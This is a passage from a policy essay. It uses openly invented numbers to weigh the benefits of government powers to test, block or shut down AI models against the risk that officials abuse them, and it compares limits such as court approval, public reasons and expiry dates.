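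The approaches differ most under deep uncertainty, when experts can't agree on the probabilities or even on the possible outcomes. Winter and Bullock describe AI this way, since reasonable experts disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, what form it will take, what risks it will pose and what rules would help. They conclude that delay has its own risks, even though uncertainty makes it tempting.

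Take a power whose benefit could be anywhere from 1 to 10 units, and which could add anywhere from 0.5 to 4 points to the chance of a B costing 200. Each approach picks different figures from those ranges:

precaution against catastrophe: 10 − (0.5% × 200) = +9

precaution against tyranny: 1 − (4% × 200) = −7

expected value, using the midpoints: 5.5 − (2.25% × 200) = +1

The three people making these calculations could agree on all the evidence. Each person who takes precautions can say it is better to be safe than sorry, but each is guarding against only one of the dangers. An expected-value calculation includes both, but the midpoint of such a wide range is little more than a guess.

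Precaution is easier to justify when only one of the harms is irreversible. A 45-day hold on a model that might help someone make a virus is a sensible precaution against catastrophe, because a mistaken hold would delay the developer and cost it money, while a mistaken release could kill people. The argument for precaution against tyranny is stronger if a proposal would give one official permanent control over every powerful model, and the government could get most of the safety benefit in a less dangerous way. When both harms are irreversible, precaution doesn't settle the matter, and someone has to compare how likely each harm is.

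### Do invented probabilities help?

The 2.5-point figure in the first example came from a guess that A would cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 points, though it can look like a measurement. If the true reduction were 0.05 points, A would be worth 0.5 units, and a B that did 200 units of harm would justify refusal at only 0.25 points. Current evidence can't distinguish between those two guesses, so the objection to false precision is right about the formula's output.

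Even forecasts based on real data can be wrong. Winter and Bullock cite the International Energy Agency, which for over a decade repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year. Annual statistics exist for solar power, but not for AI catastrophes or politically motivated blocking.

A legislator who avoids numbers is still guessing at the probability. If they reject a power worth 5 units because it might lead to B, which would do 200 units of harm, they are acting as if the power raises the probability of B by more than 2.5 percentage points. Writing that figure down lets other people dispute it and check later how wrong it was.

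The rule is most useful when a legislator first calculates the break-even point, the added probability at which refusing the power becomes the better choice. If that point is 40%, they don't need to know whether the added probability is 1% or 3%. But if a small change in any guess reverses the answer, the calculation should not decide the vote. The legislator would do better to look for more evidence or rewrite the bill so that it passes the test under most plausible guesses.

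How bad B would be depends partly on values, so data cannot settle it. Two legislators can agree that A raises the chance of censorship by one percentage point and still vote differently because one puts the harm from censorship at 200 units and the other at 1,000.

### How a useful power can fail

Volokh's "slippery slope inefficiency" occurs when a popular measure fails because people fear what it will lead to. For example, 60 members of a 100-member legislature might like a testing power on its own merits, but 15 of them would vote against it because they expect it to lead to censorship. The power would get 45 votes and fail. All 60 would have preferred testing without censorship to no testing, but nobody could credibly offer them that.

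Promises are weak evidence because a legislature can't bind its successors and because sincere people change their minds. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but in September 2026 he told state agencies to draft rules that included a shutdown requirement similar to the bill's, as Kuang reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). He may have been right both times, but anyone who relied on his opposition in 2024 would have been disappointed within two years.

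The inefficiency is worst when A's benefit is small. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that even some supporters of gun rights may think registration could help solve a few crimes. But since the benefit seems modest, even a small chance that registration leads to confiscation is a sensible reason for them to oppose it. Supporters of a safety power can therefore improve its chances of being adopted by making it more effective as well as safer.

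Another response is to judge a proposal by its supporters. Volokh calls this the ad hominem heuristic, which means opposing by default even minor proposals from groups known to want broader ones. He thinks it may be more rational than it sounds, because such groups will probably return for the next step if they win. A voter using this shortcut in June 2026 might have opposed the power to block releases because its advocates would want more, and Dario Amodei did propose controls on training by November. But new incidents had given him a reason to ask for more, and the shortcut doesn't help a voter judge whether he was right. It can also make compromise impossible, because a group that admits its long-term aims will find it harder to win support for a modest bill.

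### Refusal compared with a limited power

Two essays published on 20 October 2026 dealt with the missing limits. Londoño argued that guardrails on the government are as urgent as guardrails on the companies it can punish. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warned that it was dangerously unclear who would trigger an AI kill switch, what it would shut off, and when using it would be justified. A legislator could ask for written answers to those questions before supporting any shutdown bill.

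Others have asked for limits without assuming that officials acted in bad faith. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, argues that the technical case against Anthropic's models needed a structured process even if it was sound. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for Congress to pass a law that binds both this administration and the next.

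The table compares some ways of granting the blocking power discussed above, again with invented numbers and a B costing 200 units.

| Option | Benefit of A | Added probability of B | Expected loss from B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grant A without limits | 5 | 3 points | 6 | −1 |
| Require a court's approval | 4 | 1 point | 2 | +2 |
| Require public reasons for each order | 5 | 2 points | 4 | +1 |
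| Let A expire after three years | 4.5 | 2 points | 4 | +0.5 |

Requiring court approval makes a power less useful because some orders would come too late, but it forces officials to show their evidence to someone they don't control. It works less well if judges defer to any claim about national security. Requiring officials to publish their reasons would cause little delay. A company could use those reasons to show that officials had treated a rival's equally capable model more gently, although officials would have to keep some technical details secret. An expiry date gives Congress a chance to drop a power that officials have misused. Congress can also let a useful power lapse, as it did with the chemical-security programme, or make a power permanent, as it did with most of the expiring parts of the Patriot Act.

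A later Congress could remove any of these limits. If there were a one-in-four chance that it would abolish court approval, and abuse then became as likely as under an unlimited power, the added probability would be:

(0.75 × 1 point) + (0.25 × 3 points) = 1.5 points

The expected loss would be 3 units, still less than the benefit of 4. A limit doesn't have to be permanent to be worth including, but its supporters should account for the chance of losing it.

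Assigning zero to refusal is also optimistic if refusal leaves officials relying on informal pressure. Refusal will not end public demand for action. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September 2026 poll in which half of American adults wanted AI development paused, so a legislator who defeats a narrow bill may face a broader one after the next accident.

### What should change the decision later

Legislators should say in advance which findings would change their votes, because after an accident or scandal almost everyone can find support for what they already believed.

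Someone who refused a blocking power should reconsider if a dangerous release occurs that the power would have stopped. An accident the power could not have prevented is not a reason to grant it, however frightening. Repeated use of older laws against AI companies would be another reason to reconsider, since it would make the feared outcome (B) more likely even without the new power (A). A court ruling that barred that use would strengthen the case for refusal.

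Someone who granted the power should reconsider if officials block one company's model but allow an equally capable rival model without explaining why. They should also reconsider if testers repeatedly approve models that later prove dangerous, because the power would then do less good than they had assumed. If officials use the power for a purpose outside the statute, Congress should suspend it after the first case.

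Years without a scandal are weaker evidence than they seem. Imagine a legislator who thinks it equally likely that the new office is careful, with a 2% chance of abusing its power in any year, or careless, with a 20% chance. If every abuse became public, three quiet years would lower the probability that the office is careless from 50% to:

0.80³ / (0.80³ + 0.98³) ≈ 35%

If only a quarter of abuses became public, the yearly chances of a visible abuse would be 5% and 0.5%, and the same three years would lower the probability only to:

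0.95³ / (0.95³ + 0.995³) ≈ 47%

In the second case, the legislator has learned almost nothing. The law therefore has to make abuses visible from the start. For example, it could require officials to record every request they make to a company, including informal ones, and let an outside auditor inspect the record.
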